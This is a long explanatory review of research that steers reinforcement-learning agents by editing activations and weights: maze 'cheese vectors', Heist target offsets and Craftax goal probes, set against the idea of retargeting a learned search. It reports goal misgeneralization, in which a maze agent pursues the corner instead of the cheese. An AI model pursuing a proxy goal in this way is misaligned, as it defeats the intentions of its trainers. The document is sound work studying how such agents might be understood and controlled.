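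A second measurement gave a less clear result. Over 30 mazes, they averaged the change in action probabilities across all the open squares:

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made little difference for the randomly chosen channels. It made a small difference for the cheese-tracking channels, though the team thought the effect was weaker than expected if these channels encoded only the cheese's position. They also noted that the same average could come from many tiny changes or a few large ones. Most squares in a maze are in corridors where the mouse has little to decide, so a change that matters at one junction barely affects the average. The test at decision squares is probably a better measure of whether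 the channels influence where the mouse ends up.

### Setting one activation to +5.5

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, then setting a large value elsewhere in the channel's map should draw the mouse there. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5 and let the later layers compute the action probabilities as usual. Because the network has no memory, they had to repeat the edit at every step. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation instead of to the cheese.

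The value +5.5 is far outside channel 55's usual range. It is roughly nine times the value of about 0.6 that the channel normally has where there is cheese. The team chose +5.5 by trying a range of values on a single maze, then used it on others. Higher values are not always better when steering a network, and random changes similar in size to the team's other edits made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

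The edit also directs the mouse to an area rather than an exact square. The activation map has 16 by 16 cells and the game grid has 25 by 25 squares, so an experimenter can choose from at most 256 locations, each covering about one and a half squares in each direction.

The rest of the channel's map seems to matter little. Mini and colleagues kept the single high value and replaced all the others with one slightly negative number. The mouse went to the chosen place about as well as before, though the real cheese attracted it a little less, presumably because the replacement had erased the cheese's own positive values. The useful part of the signal is the position of the high value, which is similar to the pair of coordinates that a hand-written route planner takes as its destination.

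### Measuring how well the edit works

Videos of a mouse going to the right place can be misleading, since an experimenter can pick the best ones. Mini and colleagues therefore measured success with the normalized path probability. Take the shortest route from the start to the target square, and let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that the network gives to the correct action at each of its n steps. The score is their geometric mean:

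P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, suppose the target is four steps away and the network gives the correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, the chance that the mouse walks straight there without a wrong move. The fourth root of 0.324 is about 0.75, so the score is 0.75.

Taking the root makes long and short routes comparable. If the network gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 at every step, the mouse completes a four-step route without error 66 per cent of the time and a 20-step route 12 per cent of the time, but both routes score 0.9.

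The team took the first 100 mazes, removed the cheese, and aimed the mouse at every open square in turn. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing one activation in each of the 11 cheese-tracking channels, with a smaller value of +1.0, raised the average to 0.695. A mouse that chose evenly among the five actions would score 0.2.

These scores don't measure how often the mouse reaches the target. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1.3 per cent of the time, or 2.6 per cent at 0.695. But the score counts any delay as a failure, so a mouse that stood still a third of the time and otherwise took the correct step would score 0.67 on every route, even though it would always arrive. An average can also include both squares that the mouse reaches almost every time and squares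 that it hardly ever reaches.

The average also includes squares on the way to the corner, which the mouse would have visited without any edit. To allow for this, Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance from the route to the corner, so the edit helped even for targets that remained hard to reach.

The team removed the cheese from the mazes to reduce variation in the results, so the measurements show how strongly the edit attracts the mouse when it competes only with the corner. In several of the team's examples, the edit also attracted the mouse more strongly than real cheese elsewhere in the maze, but the averages do not measure how often that happens.

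### Where the edit fails

The main limit is that steering works less well for targets farther from what Mini and colleagues call the top-right path, the route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. In a test that edited seven channels, the average score was roughly 0.9 for targets on this route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. When a target is far off the route, the mouse usually goes towards the corner instead.

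A reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes. One of the researchers stressed that they had not yet measured this, but guessed about 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, with about 11 activations changed.

In some mazes the edit did not change the mouse's most probable route. The average score also fell as mazes got larger, perhaps partly because larger mazes have more squares far from the top-right path.

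Part of this weakness comes from the network rather than the edit. The trained mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner, so even a convincing imitation of cheese should fail in the same places, because it acts through the same cheese signal.

When the team placed real cheese on each target square and left the network unmodified, the scores were higher than with any of their edits. They concluded that the network must also register the cheese outside the 11 channels. This conclusion fits the finding that changing more channels worked better than changing one channel by a larger amount.

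### From the cheese's position to the next move

The experiment shows that the later layers respond to a position that people can write into the network, but not that they search for a route to it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a paper about a puzzle-solving network, criticises the maze work and several similar studies for finding what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it learned. Mini and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

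Convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring cells, so in principle a network could spread numbers outward from the cheese, much as the grid program in the first section does. It could also have learned local rules that usually lead the right way in mazes without loops. Either method could explain why redirection works in newly generated mazes, which a simple table of stored routes could not.

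Trim and Grayston tested whether the network's pull towards the corner was a habit or more like a target. In one maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability above 80 per cent, which might have been a habit of moving up. So they built a maze in which the mouse could go up or left, and left led to the corner. The network chose left with a probability of 96 per cent. The test resembles the one with the left-hand exit in the first section, and it suggests that the network finds its way to the corner instead of just drifting up and right.

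They also tested whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the mouse visits on its way to the cheese. If so, the mouse should head for the cheese from there. But when they put the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese, the network gave the moves towards the cheese a combined probability below 10 per cent. Each of these tests used a single maze, so the results are suggestive at best.

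A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, traces the mouse's choice to the last convolutional layer. It compares two mazes that differ in one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 reacted very differently to the two mazes, with activations that added up to about 36 when the cheese was up and much less when it lay in another direction. Channel 73 did the same for "right", and other channels seemed to stand for "left" or "down".

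The follow-up then selected large mazes in which the mouse stood on a decision square and channel 121's total activation was above 30. When the cheese was in its usual region, up was the way to the cheese in 99.5 per cent of these mazes, and the mouse almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, up was the way to the cheese in 39 per cent of them and the way to the corner in the other 61 per cent, but the mouse still went up 95 per cent of the time. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner.

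The layers after this one seem to treat a high value in channel 121 as "go up", whether the channel is responding to the cheese or to the corner. The proposed explanation is that many such components each push the mouse in some direction, and the mouse takes the direction with the strongest total push. The follow-up's guess is that the corner's influence may be left over from early training, if the network learned to go to the corner before it learned to look for cheese.

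The last test zeroed channel 121 in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a push upwards usually does harm. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for the original network. In 15.7 per cent of the mazes only the edited network found the cheese, and in 3.5 per cent only the original did. The edit helped by removing one of the pushes upwards, without giving the mouse a new target. It would probably make the mouse worse at finding cheese at the top of the maze.

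## Adding and subtracting goal vectors in the same maze network

Before Mini and colleagues found the single activation that redirects the mouse, they tried a cruder edit that changes a whole layer at once. This edit, the first they thought of, makes the mouse ignore the cheese. A second edit of the same kind draws the mouse to the top-right corner. Neither needs further training. There is disagreement about whether these edits change the network's goal or only its perception of the maze.

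### How the team made the cheese vector

The team drew the same maze twice, once with cheese and once without, with the mouse on its starting square both times. They ran the network on each picture, recorded the 32,768 activations of the layer halfway through, and subtracted the second list from the first:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the same layer at every step the mouse took in that maze.

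On the starting square, subtracting this difference has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, because it leaves the activations the network would have had without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the two may no longer be equivalent, because the team kept subtracting the difference measured at the start, and the cheese may affect the activations differently when the mouse is somewhere else.

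Their example uses an imaginary layer with two activations. With the mouse at the start, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). Later, the mouse is in the top-right corner, and the picture with cheese gives (0, 0). Subtracting the cheese vector sends (−1, −1) to the later layers. If a picture without cheese would also have given (−1, −1) there, the edit has the same effect as removing the cheese. If it would have given (0, −2), the later layers receive activations that match neither picture and may not respond sensibly.

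The structure of the network makes the first outcome more likely than it sounds. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring cells, so halfway through the network the cheese and the mouse have each affected only a patch of each activation map. If the two patches did not overlap at the start and do not overlap now, the cheese makes the same difference to the activations in both cases, and the subtraction exactly restores the activations without cheese. The result can differ from those activations only when the mouse is, or was at the start, fairly close to the cheese, which will happen often in small mazes.

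### What the cheese vector does in 100 mazes

The team tested the edit at the decision square in 100 mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of the action leading to the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. That probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Actions that led to neither the cheese nor the corner, such as standing still or turning back, were about as probable as before, so most of the lost probability went to the route to the corner.

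Subtracting the cheese vector leaves the mouse able to find its way, whereas random changes of about the same size made its behaviour incoherent. This is evidence against the worry that any large disturbance in the middle of the network would make the mouse ignore the cheese.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. This surprised the team, who had first guessed that the vector measured a general motivation to get cheese, so that adding it would make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly.

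The vector from one maze worked in a second maze that had different walls but cheese in the same place, and did nothing in a third where the cheese was elsewhere. This also counts against the guess that the vector represents a general motivation, which should have carried over wherever the cheese was. The result would make sense if the vector is mostly a patch of numbers at the cheese's position on the network's activation map. Subtracting it when the cheese is elsewhere would then change the wrong part of the map and leave the real cheese signal intact. Each cell of the map covers more than one square of the maze, which may be why the vector still often works when the cheese has moved by a square or two.

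In a March 2023 post, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, reported that the method also worked in nearly all of the other 14 networks from the same group, which had trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. He had predicted, with 80 per cent confidence, that it would clearly work in at least seven. The exceptions were the 1 by 1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so has no cheese-seeking to suppress, and the 2 by 2 network, which does so too rarely to give a clear answer. In the 14 by 14 network, the edited mouse seemed to avoid the cheese slightly, and Turner suspected that he should have subtracted a smaller amount.

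### The top-right vector

A colleague had told Turner that if one vector was all they could find, the method was probably a quirk of cheese. Turner had already failed to find others in January, but he now knew the network better and gave himself a day. Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when the furthest square it can reach there is closer to the actual corner. So Turner took a maze, opened a corridor to the extreme top-right corner, and ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged. The top-right vector is the difference:

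top-right vector = activations with the corridor − activations without it

He gave this first attempt a 30 per cent chance of working, and it worked. (The main text of Mini and colleagues gives the subtraction in the opposite order. This is probably a slip, since their appendix agrees with Turner.)

In one of the team's standard examples, the unedited mouse ignores the cheese, heads right and settles in a dead end well below the top-right corner. With the top-right vector added, it goes to the corner. Over the 100 mazes, adding the vector made the route to the corner more probable at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and in one of them it was zero.

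Turner also varied the vector's strength in the example maze. It had a minor effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength. At five and ten times full strength, the main further change was that the mouse went up instead of down in the right-most column. At twenty times, it tended to go down or left, away from the corner. He found it puzzling that the mouse still behaved roughly reasonably at ten times, since such activations had never occurred in training.

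The top-right vector carries over between mazes better than the cheese vector does. The vector from the example maze sent the mouse to the top-right corner of a second maze. In a third, the mouse seemed to go up and then right, but did not quite reach the corner. With a vector from a very small maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of a large one. This may be because small mazes sit in the centre of the picture, so their top-right corner lies where a large maze has its middle. If so, the vector marks a place in the picture that is usually, but not always, at the top right of the maze.

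Subtracting the top-right vector did not drive the mouse away from the corner. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

### Using both vectors at once

When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The combined effect was roughly the sum of the two separate effects. The team had half expected the edits to interfere, because both change the same 32,768 numbers.

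Turner hoped that researchers could find many such vectors for an AI system, such as one for niceness and another for reasoning about deception. Each could be added or subtracted, strongly or weakly, or left out. With five settings per vector, ten vectors would give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. His algebraic value-editing conjecture holds that people can deeply change many properties that matter for alignment without retraining, by adding differences between activations. He put 60 per cent on a version for language models after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, lowered that to 35 per cent when other vectors failed, and then raised it to 65 per cent. Steering vectors for language models have since become their own research field.

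The maze result supports only a weak version of this. The two edits hardly conflict, because a mouse that ignores the cheese already heads for the corner. A harder test would combine edits that steer the mouse towards different places. Each vector also works in only one direction, either added or subtracted. If that were typical, each vector would have three settings instead of five, and ten vectors would give about 59,000 combinations.

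### Whether the edits change a goal or a perception

Grietzer suggested an explanation for the one-sided results. Subtracting the cheese vector may signal to the network that there is nothing at a particular place in the maze, and adding it may signal that there is definitely cheese there. If the network already detects the cheese perfectly well, the added signal changes nothing. On this explanation, the vector should transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place, and the team then confirmed that it does.

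The same reasoning seems to apply to the top-right vector. The two pictures used to compute it differ only in a corridor, so adding the vector might make the network respond as if the corridor were open. Subtracting it would signal that the corridor is closed, which it already is.

| Edit | What it would report, if it changes perception | What the mouse did |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | No cheese here | Mostly ignored the cheese |
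| Add the cheese vector | Cheese here, where there already is some | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | An open corridor to the corner | Went to the corner more often |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No corridor, where there already is none | No change |

The account predicts all four results, whereas a vector that measured how strongly the network pursues something should work in both directions. But there are exceptions. Mini and colleagues show two mazes where subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture and another where it did not, and they call hiding the cheese an important approximation. In the 6 by 6 network, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze. The account also doesn't easily explain why the top-right vector transfers between mazes, since a corridor from one maze would often run through the walls of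 another. Mini and colleagues' suggestion that the vector raises the corner's "priority" avoids this problem. Nobody has checked whether the vector and a real corridor have the same effect at every square, as the team did for the cheese, and that comparison would help decide between the two readings.

One reader of the team's first write-up was fairly sure that the mouse simply stops seeing the cheese. Subtracting the vector from the image's pixels would trivially delete the cheese, the reader argued, and the same subtraction should work at every layer that is still decoding the image. On this view, the layer where it stops working would be where the network starts planning its moves.

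That would be a useful experiment, but a failure at a late layer would be hard to interpret. *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, the follow-up study that found the "go up" channel, reports that high values in the last convolutional layer occur only around the mouse's position. A vector recorded with the mouse at the start would therefore be in the wrong place once the mouse moved, whether or not that layer is involved in planning. Turner had subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer, but only to pick one that looked interesting. *Exploring shard like behavior*, a 2024 probing study, also found no clean boundary. Every layer consistently encodes whether there is cheese, and the cheese's nearness matters most in the later layers.

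Another reader asked why the team described channel 55, whose high values follow the cheese, as part of the mouse's motivation, since moving the cheese should change the network's belief about where the cheese is but not its goal. Grietzer answered that several channels follow the cheese and seem to set off different computations. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze. He described each channel as a perceptual gate to a slightly different way of pursuing cheese.

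Turner replied that changing where the network represents the cheese as being is part of retargeting its cheese-seeking. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he means the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. He thinks any motivation will turn out to be made of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, and that people will find this odd the first few times they see it. Someone who objects that a channel only records where the cheese is may be expecting a further ingredient that does not exist.

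The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts but didn't think this settled the matter. Editing beliefs may control a mouse in a maze, the reader argued, but a more capable system makes complicated plans, and there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would lead it to put the red balls in the blue basket or pet all the cats. Some other part of the system might allow that kind of control, and the reader would use the word "values" only for that part.

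I think the reader has the stronger argument about retargeting, even if Turner is right about motivation. Turner counts a network as wanting something if, in some contexts, its computation steers towards that thing. By that broad definition, telling a driver that her dentist has moved changes what she wants. Turner's own illustration is similarly ambiguous. He imagines subtracting a person's brain activity while watching television from their activity while watching television and smelling a doughnut, then adding the difference later at work to make them want doughnuts. But the added activity might only make them smell a doughnut that isn't there. They might eat one in either case, so eating it wouldn't show whether the added activity had changed what they want or only what they smell.

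False beliefs also fade in systems that can check them. The maze network has no memory, and the team repeats the edit at every step, so the mouse can't learn that the imaginary cheese isn't there. An agent that remembered reaching the spot and finding no cheese could start to distrust the signal.

Turner conceded that he did not think it very practical to retarget the search of a system with general human-level abilities, and said this kind of control was not his main reason for being excited about the work. He wanted to understand how training builds motivations, so that people could choose training processes that produce the ones they want, and to find new steering techniques. These aims are more modest than Wentworth's plan, which depends on replacing the target itself.

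### Whether the maze network searches

Wentworth's plan also needs a learned search, and the maze network may not have one. The network runs its 15 convolutional layers once per step and has no memory, so it cannot continue a half-finished search on the next move. In the largest mazes, the start and the top-right corner are at least 48 steps apart, so the grid program from the first section would need at least 48 rounds of numbering to connect them, more than three times the number of layers in the network. The network's later layers use coarser maps, in which one cell covers several squares, so information travels further per layer. But each cell must then represent several squares and the walls between them. If the network works out whole routes, it must use some shortcut.

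The game's mazes follow a pattern that the network could have learned to exploit. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* points out that, counting rows and columns from zero, squares where both numbers are even are always open and squares where both are odd are always walls. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, this fixes 313 of the 625 squares in advance. On any other open square, the mouse can move in only two directions. Rules that rely on this pattern would fail in a maze without it.

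The mouse's choices between cheese and corner don't look like the product of a search either, since they depend partly on straight-line distance. But these choices are weak evidence about how the network finds its route, because it could pick a target with a crude rule about visual closeness and then use a proper search to reach it.

In the follow-up study's account, the last layers add up pushes in each direction and the mouse goes where the total is strongest, which needs no search. Some channels push in more than one direction, such as channel 21, which seems to mean "down or left". The information is also spread across many channels. Zeroing 16 of the most important ones changed the mouse's behaviour a lot in the study's example maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. An earlier part of the network has to work out that the way to the cheese starts by going up, even if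 the cheese is below and to the right. Neither study explains how the network does this, so that step could still be a search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies where a puzzle-solving network stores its plans, how it extends them and what makes it abandon one. No one has identified comparable mechanisms in the maze network.

The maze experiments show that people can redirect a trained network with little effort, but nobody has shown that this network searches. Wentworth's argument is about networks with a general search, and this may not be one. Both the successes and the failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a search can be retargeted.

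The evidence is ambiguous even on Shah's objection that a search's skill may be tied to its old target. The mouse often fails to reach places far from its usual route to the corner. It may be unable to find the way, in which case the skill does not carry over to new targets, or it may be able to find the way but be pulled more strongly toward the corner. Removing that pull and checking whether the mouse reaches distant cheese would separate the two explanations. Zeroing the "go up" channel was a step toward this test, and it helped the mouse find cheese in the bottom-right corner, so the pull caused at least some of the failures. But the edited mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half of the mazes.

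## An agent with four targets redirected by shifting its activations

The maze game rewards the mouse only for reaching the cheese. Many tasks require an agent to reach several targets in turn, so its network also has to keep track of which one comes next. A student at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on such a task for a recent master's thesis and looked for edits that would change which target it pursued. The student is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes a degree on the same subject with the same supervisor, Jonathan Shock.

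### Three keys and a gem

The agent plays Heist, a game from the Procgen collection in which it walks through a maze to steal a gem. Up to three coloured locks stand in its way, and it needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red. According to *EnvGen* (2024), a paper that uses Heist to test a training method, the game gives a score only for stealing the gem. The keys are therefore subgoals, useful only because they open the locks. The simplest levels have no keys or locks.

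The agent's network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network, so that there would be less to analyse. Training ran for about 800 million steps, four times as many as for the maze network. It also needed an unlimited supply of generated levels, because the small network never learned the game well from the usual 200 to 500 fixed ones. The trained agent mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

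### How the network marks the current target

In the first experiment, the agent started at the foot of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At every step of a single walk, the author ran the network on four versions of the picture, identical except that the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. In the Heist network's later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, with a different average level for each. Mini and colleagues' earlier finding of channels that specialise in tracking the cheese might have suggested separate channels for each object.

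Suppose a channel averages −9, −8 and −6 over three steps when the object is the blue key, and −7, −6 and −4 when it is the green key. The two series rise together and always differ by 2, so their correlation is 1. The measured correlations between objects averaged 0.956 in one layer, conv3a, and 0.931 in a later one, conv4a. The four pictures show the same walls and the same path, which probably explains some of this correlation. The gap between the series is more informative, since only the object can have caused it.

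The author then followed the channels through complete levels. The average activation of several channels jumped each time the agent collected something. In maps of channel 18 in conv4a, strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object rise to almost zero, which may explain the jumps. Over one level, channel 18's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

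The average activation roughly tracks the agent's progress through the level. A very negative average means the agent still has to visit most of the maze, so the blue key comes next. An average near zero means little is left except the gem. Because the order of collection never changes in ordinary levels, the activations would look the same whether they recorded the current target or what remains to be collected.

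This ambiguity also affects the linear probes trained to identify the current target. Their accuracy was 96.6 per cent in conv2a and 99.3 per cent in conv3a, but only 20 per cent in conv1a, the first layer. A probe could reach the higher figures by detecting which keys are still in the picture, even if the network doesn't represent a target. Other probes, trained to predict the direction of the next move, were most accurate in a layer after the convolutional ones, at 67.3 per cent. The author concludes that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to reach it. But the direction probes on conv3a were right 63.6 per cent of the time, so the two stages overlap a good deal.

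The network starts with separate signals for different targets. In conv1a, five channels each identify the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five do so for the red key, and three for the gem. Later layers seem to merge these signals into the shared channels.

Sharing could still be an illusion if each later channel mixes several signals that the network keeps apart. To check, the author trained sparse autoencoders on two layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment, in the hope that each number will stand for one thing. These lists had four times as many numbers as the layer had channels, and they preserved nearly all of the agent's performance. Their numbers still responded to several objects at different levels, as the channels had. This supports sharing, though failing to find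 separate signals doesn't prove that none exist.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation marks the target, changing the level should change the target. The author built a maze with four arms, no locks and a different object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any object. Going straight to the gem would have earned the reward soonest, but the unedited agent took the blue key, which was useless there, first 93 per cent of the time.

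The author then added a single number, or offset, to every activation in a layer and tried a range of values.

| Layer | Offset | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | None | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem, 50% |

The agent could still find its way with the offset in place, though at the most extreme values it more often collected nothing. The author had also tried steering vectors like those for the maze network, but they gave much less precise control.

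The progress bar explains the green key well. If the three keys contribute equally to channel 18's rise of 11.8, each adds about 4. An offset of +4.8 would put the channel at roughly the level it reaches after the agent has collected the blue key, when the green key comes next. This estimate is rough, since other channels may rise by different amounts.

By the same reasoning, an offset of about +8 in conv4a should send the agent to the red key. Instead, the agent went to the red key after a shift in the opposite direction, which should resemble an earlier stage of the game, and it did so less reliably. The author is unsure why and suggests that the signal may wrap around, as a clock does after 12. The author also suspects that it is hard to steer the agent to the red key because that key always comes last, so training gave the network the strongest tendency not to take it first. The gem comes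 even later, and no offset in conv4a got the agent to take it more than 3 per cent of the time.

In conv2a, a positive offset steered the agent toward the red key, so even the sign of the offset depends on the layer. Nobody can yet predict which value will select which object, so targeting a particular object requires trying values layer by layer until one works.

The gem result in conv1a also has more than one possible explanation. The author suggests that an edit this early takes effect before the network selects a target, and so bypasses the learned order. The edit might instead change how the network identifies objects. The keys differ in colour, and conv1a contains the channels that distinguish them, so shifting all of its activations could cause the network to process one object as another.

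It is also unclear whether the offset selects an object or an arm of the maze. The agent reached the green key 94 per cent of the time, and the objects' positions within each arm varied between trials. The agent must have been following the key if the objects also swapped arms, but if the key always lay in the same arm, the offset could have just pushed the agent in that direction. Moving the key to another arm without changing the offset would show whether the agent follows the key.

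### Setting regions to zero

Another edit sets activations to zero in the regions of the map that cover three of the four arms. The maze stays the same, and the agent can still walk anywhere. In every test, it went to the arm whose activations were unchanged. In one example, the unedited agent headed for the blue key, and the edited one went to the green key in the remaining arm.

Zero is close to a region's normal value after the agent has collected the object there. So the edit probably makes the network treat three arms as finished, much as subtracting the cheese vector mostly hid the cheese. The network may still choose in its usual way, with only one arm left to choose from.

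The author describes the negative values both as marking where the agent still has to go and as suppressing targets it should not pursue yet. If they mainly suppressed targets, removing them should have drawn the agent into the edited arms. The agent stayed away, which fits the first description better.

The edit acts on places rather than objects. When the objects were shuffled among the arms, setting a region to zero still kept the agent out of it, whichever object was there. The edit therefore cannot make the agent seek the green key wherever it is. Suppose the green key is in the top arm and someone sets the other three arms to zero. The agent goes up and takes the green key. If the green and red keys then swap places, the same edit sends the agent up to the red key. To make it follow the green key, an operator would have to find the key in each new maze and choose the regions accordingly.

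The edit works with only 13 of the layer's 32 channels. The author began with all 32 and dropped them from the edit one at a time, for as long as it kept the agent out of the chosen regions in every test. Some of the remaining channels mattered much more than others, and dropping one more lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent. Every channel in this set is needed, though dropping them in a different order might have left a smaller set. The signal still seems to be spread widely, since 13 channels make up 41 per cent of the layer. In the maze network, the channels that Mini and colleagues found tracking the cheese made up 9 per cent of their layer.

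### Whether the edits use the network's own way of choosing

The offset mimics a later stage of the game, but the author worries that it may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one the network uses to choose targets in normal play. If so, redirecting the agent reliably would reveal little about how it normally chooses them.

When the agent actually collects the blue key, activations rise mainly in the region around that key. The offset instead raises every activation in the layer by the same amount, including those over the walls and around the blue key, which is still there. The later layers therefore receive a combination of activations that normal play is unlikely to produce.

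Another of the author's experiments has the same problem. The four objects lay at the ends of a branching maze, and the author set one channel to a chosen value at a single location, much as Mini and colleagues had done with channel 55. Different values drew the agent to different objects, which fits the idea that the channel's activation level marks the target. However, most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The author concludes that these tests show more about what the network's weights can respond to than about how the agent normally behaves.

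Setting regions to zero gives better evidence, because zero is within the normal range. This edit is still unusual, because the network receives the values of three finished arms while the objects are still in the picture.

The route the edit takes matters over a whole level, even to someone who only wants to redirect the agent. In the maze without locks, the offset is no longer needed once the agent reaches the green key. In a full level, the network's own activations would keep rising as the agent collected objects, while the offset stayed the same. A value that selects the right target at the start could then select the wrong one two keys later. Comparing the later layers of an edited agent with those of an unedited agent that has collected the blue key could help identify the route. If they match, the offset probably works through the network's normal way of choosing.

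The maze without locks is also an easy test of navigation, because the agent only has to pick an arm and walk along it. The results therefore don't resolve Shah's objection that much of a network's skill may be tied to its old target. In a harder test, the edited agent would have to reach the green key through a winding maze that it would normally cross only after taking the blue key.

All of these results come from one game and one small network, mostly at one stage of training. The author confirmed that the pattern of negative regions also appears at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels drift, so the same offsets and 13 channels may not work there. The author suggests that networks trained on a single goal may use dedicated channels, while networks with several goals reuse the same ones. But the Heist and maze networks also differ in depth, length of training and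 number of training levels, any of which could explain the contrast instead. Training the same network design on both games would be a fairer comparison.

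## A survival-game agent that changes goals after a small change of weights

The maze and Heist experiments redirected networks by editing activations, so the effect lasted only while the edit was applied. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behaviour stays. Thomas Bush, a doctoral student at Oxford, tried both methods on an agent that plays a survival game, in a preliminary study called *Searching for Goals*. He wanted to test Wentworth's plan on a small scale by finding where the agent's goal is stored and replacing it. He never found such a place, but he was able to change what the agent pursued by changing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights.

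### A game without a final goal

The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters on nine floors, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues designed the game to demand long-term planning and memory (*Craftax*, 2024). It has 65 achievements, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time the player completes it in a playthrough. The game generates a new world for each playthrough.

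Bush chose Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage a search that can serve many targets. No single goal ends the game. Many tasks depend on others. To mine iron, for example, a player needs a stone pickaxe, which requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe made from wood. The same skills, such as finding one's way and staying alive, help with nearly all tasks. This is close to the situation in which Wentworth expects a general search.

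The agent is a transformer that takes in past observations, so unlike the maze network it has a memory. Each observation is a list of 8,268 numbers that encode the type of every block and creature in view and the player's health and belongings. The agent trained for 1 billion steps, which Matthews and colleagues equate to more than six years of continuous human play. Bush picked this type of network because it was the strongest known on Craftax. The agent may still be far from mastering the game, because the methods that Matthews and colleagues tried made little progress on it.

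### Looking for a goal in the activations

If the agent plans towards one goal at a time, its activations might hold that goal. Bush trained linear probes on the activations to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. He hoped to use the directions the probes learned as steering vectors.

The probes were accurate. But Bush also trained probes on the raw observation, and they were about as accurate.

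This baseline matters because a network computes its activations from the observation. Suppose the agent has no wood and stands beside a tree, with nothing else in view. Anyone could guess that it will gather wood next, and a probe can learn to make the same prediction from any activations that still encode the tree and the empty inventory, even if the network has no goals. If probes on the observation were right 60 per cent of the time and probes on the activations 90 per cent, the network would have computed something that the observation does not make obvious. When both are right 90 per cent of the time, the probes give no evidence of this. The baseline is also harder to beat here than it would be with pictures, because a linear probe can read "tree" directly from the list of numbers but might not recognise one in pixels.

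Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, but its tie with the baseline is only weak evidence for this. If the observation nearly always makes the next task clear, an agent would tie whether or not it stored a goal. A more revealing test would use only moments when the observation leaves the choice open, such as when a cow is on one side and a tree on the other. If the agent had already chosen the cow, its activations should predict the cow better than the observation does.

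Steering with the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. This is separate evidence, but a probe can find a direction that separates the cases well even if later layers don't use it. Bush limits the conclusion to the technique he tried.

### Arithmetic on weights

Bush then considered that the goals might be stored in the weights. Some weights might determine how attractive each action is for a particular goal, without any activation representing "the current goal". To look for such weights, he used a method from research on language models.

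That research grew out of a simple subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

A task vector is the weight version of a steering vector. Adding it to the original model gives back the fine-tuned one, but people can also scale, subtract and combine task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of its texts that a classifier rated as toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency, while a random vector of the same size changed nothing. Adding the vectors of two image-recognition tasks gave one model that kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised models.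 With eight tasks, the best combined model kept 91.2 per cent.

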